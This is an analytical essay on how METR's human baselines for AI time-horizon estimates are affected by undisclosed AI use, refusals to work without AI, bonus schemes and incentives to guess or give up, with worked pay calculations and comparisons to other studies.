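Supplying the software saves baseliners from searching through settings, and any breach that still occurs is more likely to be deliberate. It is also important to pay people who report an accidental breach, because someone who expects to lose a day's pay over a stray search result has a strong reason not to mention it. The rule still leaves a gap, because baseliners usually cannot tell whether a tutorial's author used AI to write it. Evaluators probably have to accept this, and agents with internet access can read the same tutorial.

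Evaluators who allow AI tools should also specify in writing which model baseliners may use, how much they may spend and whether agents may keep running during breaks. If baseliners all bring their own tools, one may have a free chatbot while another pays for several agents to work in parallel.

### People who use AI without saying so

Some people will ignore a ban, and research on online workers gives a rough idea of how many might. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers paid to summarize research abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, had used a language model. The estimate was based on keystroke records and a classifier that recognizes machine-written text.

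A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and colleagues), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) later found that 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. That figure could easily be too low if some participants did not want to admit it.

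These rates probably overstate the problem for a study like METR's. Online workers mostly do short writing jobs for strangers who cannot see their screens, while METR recruited many baseliners through its staff and recorded them as they worked. But Kwa and colleagues do not report how many HCAST attempts they dropped for forbidden AI use, so readers cannot compare the rates.

A modest number of undetected breaches would make a task look modestly shorter. If a share q of the successful attempts secretly involved AI, and AI made those attempts s times as fast, the geometric mean of the times falls by a factor of s^q. With q = 0.2 and s = 2, the task looks 13% shorter. With the 2026 tools from the example, s is about 4.6 on a one-hour task, and the same q makes it look 26% shorter.

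Cheaters can also make up a larger share of successful attempts than of all attempts. Suppose 20% of people cheat on a hard task, and 90% of them succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Cheaters then account for 31% of the successes. Because METR computes task length from successes alone, the task would look 19% shorter if AI made cheaters twice as fast (s = 2).

### Who agrees to work without AI

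An honest baseliner may turn down work that forbids AI. The best evidence comes from METR's follow-up to its early-2025 productivity trial. From August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, ten from the earlier trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on their own open-source projects. Developers described each task before starting it, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

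| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because some developers stayed out of it and others left out tasks. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, saying "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

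Withholding a few such tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours without AI, which saves 10% on them, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Random assignment did not fully prevent bias in the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how much documentation they wrote.

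Pay may explain some of the reluctance. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so people had less reason to put up with a ban. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes the main cause was higher expectations of AI. The study design cannot separate the two causes, because the rate fell while the tools were improving. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

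METR's best guess is that AI sped up these developers more than the raw figures show. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero change, so that interpretation depends heavily on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias.

A baseline study is less exposed to one of these problems because evaluators assign the tasks, so people cannot leave out the ones they would rather do with AI without evaluators knowing. They can still refuse the job or give up. Refusals could bias estimates of task length in either direction. If the people who refuse have come to depend on AI, those who remain are unusually good at working without it, and tasks look shorter than they would for a typical engineer. But the most enthusiastic AI users may also be among the best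 engineers, and losing them would make tasks look longer.

Those who accept may also be out of practice. One developer in METR's study compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If habits have changed that much, an engineer working without AI in 2026 may take longer than the same engineer did in 2022, and a strict ban would not reproduce the 2022 time. Evaluators could test for this by giving current baseliners some tasks that others completed without AI a few years ago. The two groups would need to be similarly skilled, because slower times could otherwise reflect who signed up rather than a loss of practice.

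Evaluators could also describe the job and the pay first, mention the ban on AI tools later, and publish how many people withdrew at that point. Asking everyone how much they use AI in their normal work would show whether heavy users were more likely to withdraw.

Researchers can use a survey to estimate how much AI helps people without asking anyone to work without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and its early-2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

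### Comparing two models on one fixed task

In February 2026, METR listed experiments on fixed tasks among its possible replacements for the productivity trial. On November 30 it published the pilot mentioned earlier, in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and counted only active human time toward the eight hours.

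People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8.

The design avoids several of the problems that undermined the productivity trial. Participants never have to work without AI, so people who rely on it have no special reason to stay away, and participants don't choose their tasks. Counting active time also helps with a problem some developers had reported to METR. They would turn to another task while an agent worked on the first, and could not easily say how long either had taken. However, the agent's own running time does not count, so a model that needs long unattended runs could look better than it would to someone with a deadline.

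This kind of speed-up also depends on when progress levels off. Suppose people with the older model had nearly finished improving the script by hour five and gained very little in the last three hours. If people with the newer model reached the same final level after 4.4 hours, the measured speed-up would still be 1.8, even though people with the older model had come close to that level by hour five. Reporting the speed-up at several levels of performance would show whether this had happened. The pilot also covers only one task, and METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its papers.

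The task closely resembles the fine-tuning problem in RE-Bench. If METR had set a pass mark based on the Opus 4.6 group's final results, the Fable 5 group would have reached it in little more than half the time. Both models came out in 2026, so even "2026 tools" is too broad a description of the AI allowed in a baseline.

To express the speed-up in unaided hours, METR would need another group to do the same task without AI. It would face the same reluctance as before, but only once, because it could compare every later model with that group as long as the task stayed the same and its solutions stayed private.

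## How baseliners are paid

Few skilled engineers will give up a working day for free, especially if they have to work without AI. The amount of pay affects who signs up, and the way evaluators calculate it can affect how people work during the task.

An hourly rate pays baseliners for the extra time if a task is harder than it looked, but it also rewards them for working slowly. A fixed fee removes that reward and makes the cost predictable. However, baseliners earn less per hour if the task overruns, so a fixed fee works best for attempts with a set length.

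Evaluators often add bonuses to hourly pay. A success bonus gives someone still stuck after five hours a reason to keep trying. A speed bonus for whoever finishes sooner than the others offsets the incentive to work slowly for hourly pay, and should bring the recorded time closer to the shortest that person can manage. When the time is fixed, a prize for the best score gives people a reason to keep improving a solution that already works.

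*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed pay in 97 studies where online workers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers offered base pay in 83 of the studies, a bonus in 52 and both in 47. Most bonuses depended on performance, but a few involved luck. In one study, the researchers picked one of each person's predictions at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Across the studies, researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

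### METR's terms

In its advertisement for baseliners from early 2025, METR offered an hourly rate and two bonuses:

- Hourly rate: $100, and possibly more for people with substantial experience or skill.
- Success bonus: $50 times the average number of hours baseliners take to finish the task, for each person who completes it successfully.
- Speed bonus: $100 times the same average, for the person who completes the task successfully in the shortest time. On continuously scored tasks, the person with the highest score gets this bonus instead. If nobody succeeds, the baseliners share it equally.

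METR put the maximum bonus at $150 an hour, so the fastest person evidently gets both.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe succeed at the same task after three, four and five hours. Their average time is four hours, so each receives a $200 success bonus, and the speed bonus is $400.

| Person | Time | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 h | $300 | $200 | $400 | $900 | $300 |
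| Ben | 4 h | $400 | $200 | none | $600 | $150 |
| Chloe | 5 h | $500 | $200 | none | $700 | $140 |

METR pays $2,200 for 12 hours of work, or about $183 an hour. If all three baseliners fail after the same number of hours, they split the $400 speed bonus and receive about $433, $533 and $633. METR therefore spends the same amount on the bonus whether or not anyone succeeds.

Chloe was the slowest but earned $100 more than Ben. The speed bonus discourages slow work only in people who think they can win it. If Ana had taken five hours, Ben would have won the bonus and Ana's total would have dropped from $900 to about $733. If Ben had taken five hours, his total would have risen from $600 to about $717. Ben gains from the delay only if he has no better use for the hour, such as starting another METR task at $100 an hour. The chance to move on to other paid work can discourage delay, but it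 also gives people a reason to guess or give up early.

The advertisement does not specify whose hours count toward the average. If Chloe had failed after five hours, Ana would earn $900 if Chloe's time counted (an average of four hours) and $825 if it did not (an average of three and a half). When nobody succeeds, there are no successful times to average, so METR must have counted failed attempts or used an estimate in at least that case.

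Misunderstandings like this matter because a bonus can affect behavior only through what people believe about it. Only five of the 97 papers in the review by Kaur and colleagues discussed how researchers explained the pay to participants. In one of those studies, researchers described the reward during a tutorial and then tested participants on it. METR could do the same with a worked example like the one above.

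In another of the five studies, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. This is risky with a small pool of professionals who return for several tasks, because they have less reason to compete for the bonus once they learn that everyone gets it.

### Changes in pay, and long tasks

METR told applicants that it had recently raised the pay, in case they had heard a lower figure, so it may have paid less for earlier attempts. The bonuses in the 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues are the same kinds as those in the advertisement, but the paper does not give the amounts. The people in that study did not necessarily all work for $100 an hour plus the advertised bonuses.

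A pay rise can affect time horizons if it attracts faster people or makes the same people work harder. If METR had timed its short tasks before the rise and its long tasks after it, agents' progress would look slower than it was, just as it would if stronger engineers were given the longer tasks. METR could check for this if it recorded the pay terms with each attempt.

Pay may also have affected how long baseliners kept working. Kwa and colleagues mention that METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, although some tasks in the study take longer. If METR applied the limit strictly, anyone working past eight hours would have earned nothing more except the chance of a bonus, so it would have been reasonable to stop even if they could have finished within twelve hours.

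The prize for the highest score raises a different problem on RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks, because someone who expects to lose has little financial reason to improve a mediocre solution in the last two hours. On the advertised terms, each of three people would earn $800 in hourly pay, and the best would get another $800. But agents pass by reaching the average human score, so all three scores count equally. Paying everyone in proportion to their score would reward improvement at every level.

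### What other studies paid

Other evaluators have used simpler schemes. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each to look for security weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked participants to work for at least ten hours, so anyone who did so earned at most $200 an hour. That maximum is more than three times the $60 an hour they give as the cost of a professional tester.

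The study scored severe and technically difficult findings more highly, partly in imitation of bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Pay did not depend on the score, but all ten people found at least one critical weakness and continued to submit findings throughout their allotted time. The person who came first did a lot of research for no extra pay before getting access to the study's machine. Professionals can evidently work hard for a flat fee, though Lin and colleagues had no comparison group with bonuses. The number of valid findings ranged from 3 to 13 per person, and the study cannot show how much of that difference came from effort and how much from skill.

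Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, held a contest to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition at MIT, where about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each, or about $33 per hour of competition.

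Epoch AI does not specify whether the prizes were per team or per person. Its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, gives a prize pool of $10,000. The prizes would total $2,200 if they were per team, and between $8,800 and $11,000 if they were per person, with four or five people in a team. They therefore seem more likely to have been per person, in which case each member of the winning team earned $1,000 for an afternoon.

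Epoch AI awarded the prize by points but reported the human baseline as the share of problems solved, which was 19% for the average team. A team got one point for a general problem, two for an advanced one, and an extra point for each subject area in which it solved at least one problem. A team that had already solved a general problem might have time left for either two more general problems or one advanced problem in a new area. The two general problems would earn two points and the advanced problem three, so a team that wanted the prize should choose the advanced problem, even though this would add only one solved problem to the baseline instead of two. Epoch AI chose this scoring to get answers across a range of subjects, but it gave teams less reason to solve as many problems as they could.

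Researchers can also encourage good work by offering more paid work to whoever does best. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. For its human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning made three separate attempts at each of four papers. The researchers graded the attempts after a week and extended only the best of the three for up to three more weeks. For people on an hourly rate, such an extension could be worth far more than a typical bonus. Extending only the best attempt also avoids spending money on weak ones, but the long-run result then represents the best of three people, which is a harder standard for the agent than an average.

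Researchers who recruit online usually pay much less. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), which studied people playing a cooperative card game, paid $12 an hour plus a bonus based on both speed and accuracy:

score = −(0.5 × time_z + 0.5 × error_z)

Here time_z and error_z are a person's completion time and error rate, in standard deviations above or below the average for all participants. Someone who is one standard deviation faster than average but makes one standard deviation more errors scores zero, the same as an average participant. The formula needs many people doing the same task, because a standard deviation calculated from three baseliners is very unreliable. The top quarter of participants got $2 and the next quarter got $1, so more people have a realistic chance of a bonus than under METR's rule, where one person takes the whole speed bonus.

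*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied how well people answer test questions alone and with a chatbot. Participants received $5.00 for about 25 minutes, plus $0.10 per correct answer.

| Study | Who took part | Basic pay | Bonus or prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Skilled contractors | $100 an hour | $50 × average hours for success; $100 × average hours for the fastest success or best score |
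| Lin and colleagues | 10 cybersecurity professionals | $2,000 flat, for at least 10 hours | None |
| Epoch AI | About 40 mathematicians, in teams | $150, for 4.5 hours | $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams |
| *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* | Online workers | $12 an hour | $2 for the top quarter, $1 for the next |
| Chang and colleagues | Online workers | $5.00, for about 25 minutes | $0.10 per correct answer |

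These amounts are hard to compare without knowing the conditions attached to them. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they elicited human performance. A useful description would include the full pay formula as well as the hourly rate, because METR's two bonuses can triple a person's hourly earnings.

### Whether bonuses improve performance

Chang and colleagues tested their bonus in two pilots before the main study. The first had 100 people and no bonus, and the second had 60 people who got $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 combinations of three mathematics question sets, three AI models and three ways of answering. Conversations with the chatbot were also slightly longer with the bonus, which suggests that people tried a little harder.

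The overall gain was only 3 percentage points. If the bonus had no effect and the 27 comparisons were independent, there would be about a 2.6% chance of at least 19 favoring it. But the same people's answers appear in several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. The researchers also ran the pilots one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them, so some of the gain could come from differences between the two groups.

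Chang and colleagues had worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up the answers with other tools. They took the small size of the gain as a sign that this had not happened, and kept the bonus for the main study.

Experimental economists have long studied whether paying people for performance improves it. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that offered no, low or high payments for performance. The most common result was that payment had no effect on average performance, though it often helped in judgment tasks where trying harder leads to better answers. The review also found that people's existing knowledge, which it calls "cognitive capital", and the demands of the task matter about as much as payment does, and influence whether payment works.

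Higher pay usually made performance less varied, even when the average stayed the same. That could make a human baseline more precise. If a bonus reduced the typical error in one person's time from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 1.9, perhaps because fewer people lost focus or worked half-heartedly, six people would give about as precise an estimate of task length as ten would without the bonus.

Bonuses can also worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that students given a very small payment for each correct answer did worse than students given no such payment, while larger payments improved results. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* cites a widely used meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues (2010), which found that financial incentives reduce performance on interesting tasks. The usual explanation is that people who would have enjoyed a task lose some of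 their motivation when they start to see it as something they do for money.

The *ChatBench* result does not fit the finding on very small payments well, since accuracy still went up slightly with a reward of only ten cents. But online workers who answer school mathematics questions for $12 an hour probably do so mainly for the money, so they may have had little enjoyment to lose.

### Professionals on tasks that last hours

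METR's baseliners resemble these participants in some ways. The staff member who wrote the advertisement described the tasks as often "pretty fun to do", so bonuses could reduce baseliners' interest in them. I expect this effect to be small, because someone earning $100 an hour already has a strong financial motive.

METR's bonuses are much larger relative to basic pay than the bonus in *ChatBench*, which could add at most 26%. For a METR baseliner who takes the average time, the success bonus adds 50%, and winning the speed bonus adds another 100%. A result from a ten-cent bonus is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a $400 bonus.

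*ChatBench* also measured accuracy, while METR's task lengths depend on time. A bonus that leads people to check their work more carefully would raise accuracy and lengthen the recorded times. The *ChatBench* pilots did not test a bonus for finishing first, so they provide no evidence that METR's speed bonus makes people faster.

Whether extra effort helps also depends on the task. In the penetration-testing study, 60% of the professionals found a weakness in a server with a modern web interface, but none found the same weakness in an older server that their browsers refused to load. Lin and colleagues report that the professionals gave up at that point, while the AI agent got in with a command that skipped the browser's security check. A bonus might have persuaded someone to spend another half hour looking for a workaround, but it would have helped less if they did not know that such a command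 existed. Long tasks contain some obstacles that call for persistence and others that call for knowledge, and they give people many more chances to lose patience than a two-minute question does. Bonuses may therefore matter more for persistence on long tasks than the short experiments suggest.

Experiments that vary the bonus after people have signed up also don't measure how pay affects who signs up. For professionals, this effect may be larger than the one the experiments measure. An engineer with well-paid work elsewhere might accept $150 an hour but decline $50, while people who would accept either rate may be less busy, less experienced or more interested in the research. A guaranteed rate and an uncertain bonus may attract different people even if they pay the same on average, since the bonus appeals most to those who expect to win it.

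METR could test the effect of bonuses by randomly assigning each baseliner's tasks to either the advertised terms or a flat rate of about $183 an hour, the average cost in the example where all three people succeed. Keeping the cost similar would separate the effect of the bonuses from the effect of paying more. With the spread in times used earlier, about 42 successful attempts under each scheme, on the same mix of tasks, would reduce the typical error in the comparison to a factor of 1.2, which is precise enough to detect a large effect on speed. METR would also need to compare success rates, because if bonuses led more of the slower people to finish, their long times would raise the average and could make the bonus group look slower.

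## How pay can encourage quick guessing and giving up

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's pay terms encouraged baseliners to "make a quick guess or give up early" on hard tasks and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, because only successes count toward task length, and an engineer stuck on one task was more likely to add a success by switching to another. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also reports that baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that eight hours was usually the effective limit.

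### When leaving pays more than staying

Suppose a baseliner, Dana, has spent an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. On the advertised terms she earns $100 an hour, plus $200 if she succeeds and another $400 if hers is the fastest success. She thinks that three more hours would give her a 30% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of being the fastest. If she stays, she can expect to earn

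300 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 = $400, or $133 an hour.

On a one-hour task the bonuses are $50 and $100. If Dana puts her chances there at 90% and 40%, she can expect

100 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = $185 an hour.

Three one-hour tasks would therefore bring in $555, which is $155 more than she would earn by staying.

For any task on these terms, the expected hourly earnings from continuing are

100 + A(50p + 100f)/r

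where A is the average number of hours the task takes, p is the chance of success, f is the chance of being the fastest to succeed, and r is the number of hours the person would still put in. The hours already worked do not appear in the formula, because METR pays for them either way.

Even someone who is certain to succeed can have a reason to leave. If Dana knew that she would finish in three more hours but had no chance of being the fastest, she would earn $167 an hour by staying, less than the $185 she could earn elsewhere. She should stay only if she can finish within about 2 hours 20 minutes. Chloe, who took five hours on a four-hour task in the earlier example, was in this position after two hours.

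People who think they are nearly done have a strong reason to stay. With the same 30% and 10% chances but only half an hour of work left, Dana's expected pay would be $300 an hour. The scheme therefore tends to keep quick and confident people and lose slower people who would have succeeded.

Short tasks can cause the same problem when they overrun. Someone who needs two more hours on a one-hour task, with a 50% chance of success and no chance of being the fastest, would earn on average about $113 an hour by continuing.

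METR splits the speed bonus when nobody succeeds, which slightly increases the reward for leaving early. Its advertisement sets no minimum effort for receiving a share, so someone who left after 20 minutes would apparently get as much as someone who worked for eight hours.

These calculations assume that another task is waiting and that people act on the money alone. Dana might stay because the problem interests her, or because she wants METR to hire her again. She might also overestimate her chances and stay too long. But contractors can respond to the incentive without working out a formula, as long as they notice that short, easy tasks pay better.

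### When an unchecked answer pays

Kwa and colleagues say that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, except for submitting an HCAST answer too early. Submitting ends the attempt, so the person cannot go back and fix a wrong answer.

Suppose Dana has worked on the four-hour task for three hours and has an answer that she thinks is 60% likely to be right. Another hour of checking would raise that to 90%. If the answer is right and she submits it now, she has a 50% chance of being the fastest. An hour later, she would have only a 30% chance, because somebody else may have finished in between. Over the next hour, her choices are worth:

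- Submit now and do a one-hour task: 0.6 × 200 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 400 + 185 = $425
- Check, then submit: 100 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 400 = $388

Dana gains $37 on average by guessing, but the chance that METR gets a successful attempt falls from 90% to 60%. If the guess is right, METR records three hours for a task that would have taken her four hours to do properly.

The time pressure discourages Dana from checking. If she had a 50% chance of being the fastest even after checking, then checking would be worth $460 and she should do it. METR adds to the pressure by asking people to finish as quickly as possible. That makes sense for measuring time, but some people may take it as permission to skip a last round of tests.

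### How often METR's baseliners failed

Baseliners often succeeded less than half the time on METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the human attempts with the same kind of curve they use for agents and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that reanalyzes METR's data, puts the horizon at 98 minutes and gives the curve's slope, so readers can calculate the fitted success rate at any task length.

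Some people would have run out of time at the eight-hour limit even if everyone had been able to do the task and had kept trying. The last column of this table gives the estimated success rate in that case, again assuming that one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3.

| Task length | Success rate on METR's fitted human curve | Success rate if the eight-hour limit were the only cause of failure |
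|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 20% |

The time limit could explain nearly all the failures on 16-hour tasks but almost none on one-hour tasks. On the shorter tasks, people had hours of paid time left, so they must have given up or submitted something wrong. On the same curve, these professionals reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about eight minutes, which seems too short to reflect the ability of engineers with five years' experience.

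Pay is only one possible explanation for the failures. Kwa and colleagues write that some people lacked the expertise for their task and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or got bored. They describe these cases as a substantial fraction of the failures but do not give a figure for each cause. Some failures may also be due to the task itself, if it was unreasonably hard to get right, for example because it required guessing.

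Failures this frequent use up many attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts at each task in its later suite. If 30% of attempts succeeded, about a quarter of tasks would have no success in four attempts. In that suite, 29% of tasks had no usable human time, partly because some had too few successes.

### Should the human success rates count?

Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. They argue that, on a natural reading of "time horizon", someone with eight hours to work would have a horizon of around eight hours. They blame much of the gap on the pay scheme. METR took the same position in a January 2026 note, saying that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons.

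How much the figure would rise depends on how many failures were irrelevant. If evaluators discard the same share d of failures at every task length, the human horizon grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − d))^(1/β)

where β is the slope of the human curve, about 0.55 with natural logarithms. Discarding a quarter of the failures would raise the horizon from 98 minutes to 2.8 hours, and discarding half would raise it to 5.8 hours. To reach eight hours, METR would have to discard 58% of them. That is a lot, but the recordings might support it. METR has them and could have reviewers classify the failures without knowing what result either answer would favor.

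*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human data despite its flaws. People succeed less often on longer and harder tasks, so according to the post there is no reason to require an AI to succeed half the time at every length to count as human-level. The post adds that whether a competent engineer would finish a long project depends on the project, although many people expect such an engineer to finish one of any length. A month of routine work is different from a month spent trying to prove a difficult theorem, and it is unclear from METR's trend which kind its month-long tasks would be. The post calculates that METR's baseliners would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks. It seems to have counted a month as about 720 hours, because the same curve gives about 7% for METR's working month of 167 hours.

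The post therefore proposes measuring the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. If the agent has horizon h_a and slope β_a, and the humans have horizon h_h and slope β_h, the two curves cross at a task length t* given by

log t* = (β_a log h_a − β_h log h_h)/(β_a − β_h)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but its curve crosses the human one at about 4.5 hours, where both would succeed about 36% of the time. According to the post, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

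The crossing point can rise so fast because the agents' curves were becoming nearly as flat as the human one. As the slopes converge, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and t* goes to infinity. The post's addendum gives Claude Opus 4.5 a slope of 0.40 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.38 for the humans, and a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. Its author warns against taking that number literally.

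A figure like this is very sensitive to changes in the human data. With the humans' original 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than people at every task length anyone could test. When the post replaced that rate with 50%, to represent better-motivated people, the crossing point beyond which the model does worse than people fell to 36 minutes.

The author replies that the date when AI overtakes people at every task length is much less sensitive:

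| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date when AI is more reliable at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | September 2, 2026 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | December 28, 2026 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | April 16, 2027 |

The dates span less than eight months, but they depend on a hyperbolic curve, which by design reaches infinity on a particular date. In the post, this curve fitted the crossing points much better than an exponential one, but the result depended on which models were included. A commenter objected that the slopes of OpenAI's models showed no consistent trend toward the human slope. The author's regression found an upward trend for those models (p ≈ 0.04), but the trend across all companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added.

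To reach the 50% or 80% completion rates in the sensitivity analysis, METR would have to pay for more hours as well as change the incentives. According to the estimate in the earlier table, even fully persistent people would complete only about 20% of 16-hour tasks in eight hours.

METR's case for setting the human failures aside has its own weakness, because agents also give up and guess. Kwa and colleagues read 32 randomly chosen failures by o1 and attributed half to "premature task abandonment", which includes submitting a nonsensical answer or one the agent had not checked. For an older GPT-4 model, the figure was 8 out of 31. METR counts such attempts as failures when agents make them but excludes them when people do. If it discarded half of o1's failures at every task length, o1's horizon would roughly double from 39 minutes to 78, assuming a slope of β = 1.

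There is a reasonable argument for treating human and agent failures differently. A contractor who leaves for a better-paid task could often have continued, and an employer who needed the work done would have told them to. An agent has no better-paid task to leave for, so when it stops early, its failure is more likely to reflect a limit on what it can do. But this argument applies only to people who left because of the pay, not to those who submitted a wrong answer after checking it carefully or spent eight hours without finding the bug.

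In a reply to a comment, the post's author accepts the main point, saying that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's existing baselines but that this did not make it better than properly motivated engineers. Both sides agree that METR's data cannot show how often such engineers would succeed, but they disagree about whether a poor human comparison is better than a fixed 50% threshold. The human data is good enough to support the narrow claim that an agent outperforms METR's contractors under METR's terms, but a result that can move from 36 minutes to 800,000 years is no improvement on the fixed threshold for claims about engineers in general.

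### Does hourly pay make people slow?

Conversely, a critic could argue that hourly pay leads people to take longer than they need, which makes agents look more capable than they are.

As Ben's case showed, delaying submission is profitable only for people who have no better use for the time. Suppose Dana knows she has a correct answer. If another one-hour task is available, waiting an hour to submit means giving up $185 to earn $100. If no other task is available, she gains the $100 but may lose the speed bonus. A fall in her chance of winning it from 50% to 30% would cost her an expected $80, almost canceling the gain, while someone with no chance of being the fastest would lose nothing by waiting.

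METR's pay terms encourage people to give up on hard tasks when plenty of others are available, and encourage slower people to stretch out the work when tasks are scarce. The same person could do both in one day if tasks began to run out.

Baseliners who stalled obviously would risk being noticed. METR told them in its advertisement that they could take breaks but should work swiftly while the clock was running, and a reviewer watching the recording would notice someone who did nothing for 40 minutes. Less obvious stalling, such as reading the documentation twice, would be hard for a reviewer to object to.

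The failure rates suggest that stretching was not the main problem. A person who wanted to maximize their paid hours on a one-hour task could have kept working for another seven hours, and would probably have solved it in that time. Yet people failed an estimated 43% of one-hour tasks, based on the fitted curve. Those who succeeded could still have stretched their hours, since the data don't show whether someone was deliberately slow. METR could check whether people worked more slowly when they had no further tasks lined up.

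### What different terms would do

The table applies several possible changes to Dana's two decisions. In the first decision, she either works on the hard task for three more hours or leaves it to do three one-hour tasks. In the second, she either checks her answer for an hour or submits it unchecked and does a one-hour task.

| Terms | Stay | Leave | Check | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | $400 | $555 | $388 | $425 |
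| No speed bonus | $360 | $435 | $280 | $265 |
| Success bonus of $720 on the hard task | $556 | $555 | $856 | $737 |
| Bonuses only for answers the person has tested | $400 | $555 | $388 | $185 |
| $100 penalty for a wrong submission | $330 | $525 | $378 | $375 |
| Three more hours required before giving up | $400 | $300 for sitting idle | $388 | $425 |
| No other task until the reserved time ends | $400 | $0 and three free hours | $388 | $240 and a free hour |
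| No speed bonus, $120 for a documented failure | $444 | $435 | $280 | $265 |

Keeping people on hard tasks is expensive whatever the method. On the advertised terms, Dana's three extra hours cost METR $400 for a 30% chance of success, or about $1,333 per success, compared with about $206 per success on one-hour tasks. METR's scheme made sense for collecting many completion times cheaply, but it was a bad way to find out how often people succeed.

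Removing the speed bonus would save METR $400 on the task and stop Dana from guessing, though by a narrow margin, but she would still earn $75 more by leaving. METR would also lose its main protection against slow work, and that protection matters most when few other tasks are available. The penetration testers described earlier kept working without a bonus, but they had no other paid task to move to within the study.

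A much larger success bonus would solve both problems in the example, but METR would pay $520 more for each success. It would also have to predict which tasks people will want to abandon, which depends on the person as well as the task. A large bonus also gives people more reason to break the rules, for instance by secretly using a chatbot.

METR already pays its success bonus only to people who reach the target score. A stricter quality bar could also require the baseliner to test the answer before submitting it, which a reviewer could confirm from the recording. Guessing would then earn Dana only the $185 from her next task. Leaving would be as attractive as before, or more so if the extra requirement made her less confident of earning the bonus. Reviewers would also need to agree on what counts as a test for each task. The cooperative card game study described earlier used a milder version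 of this idea, a bonus that weighted errors and time equally.

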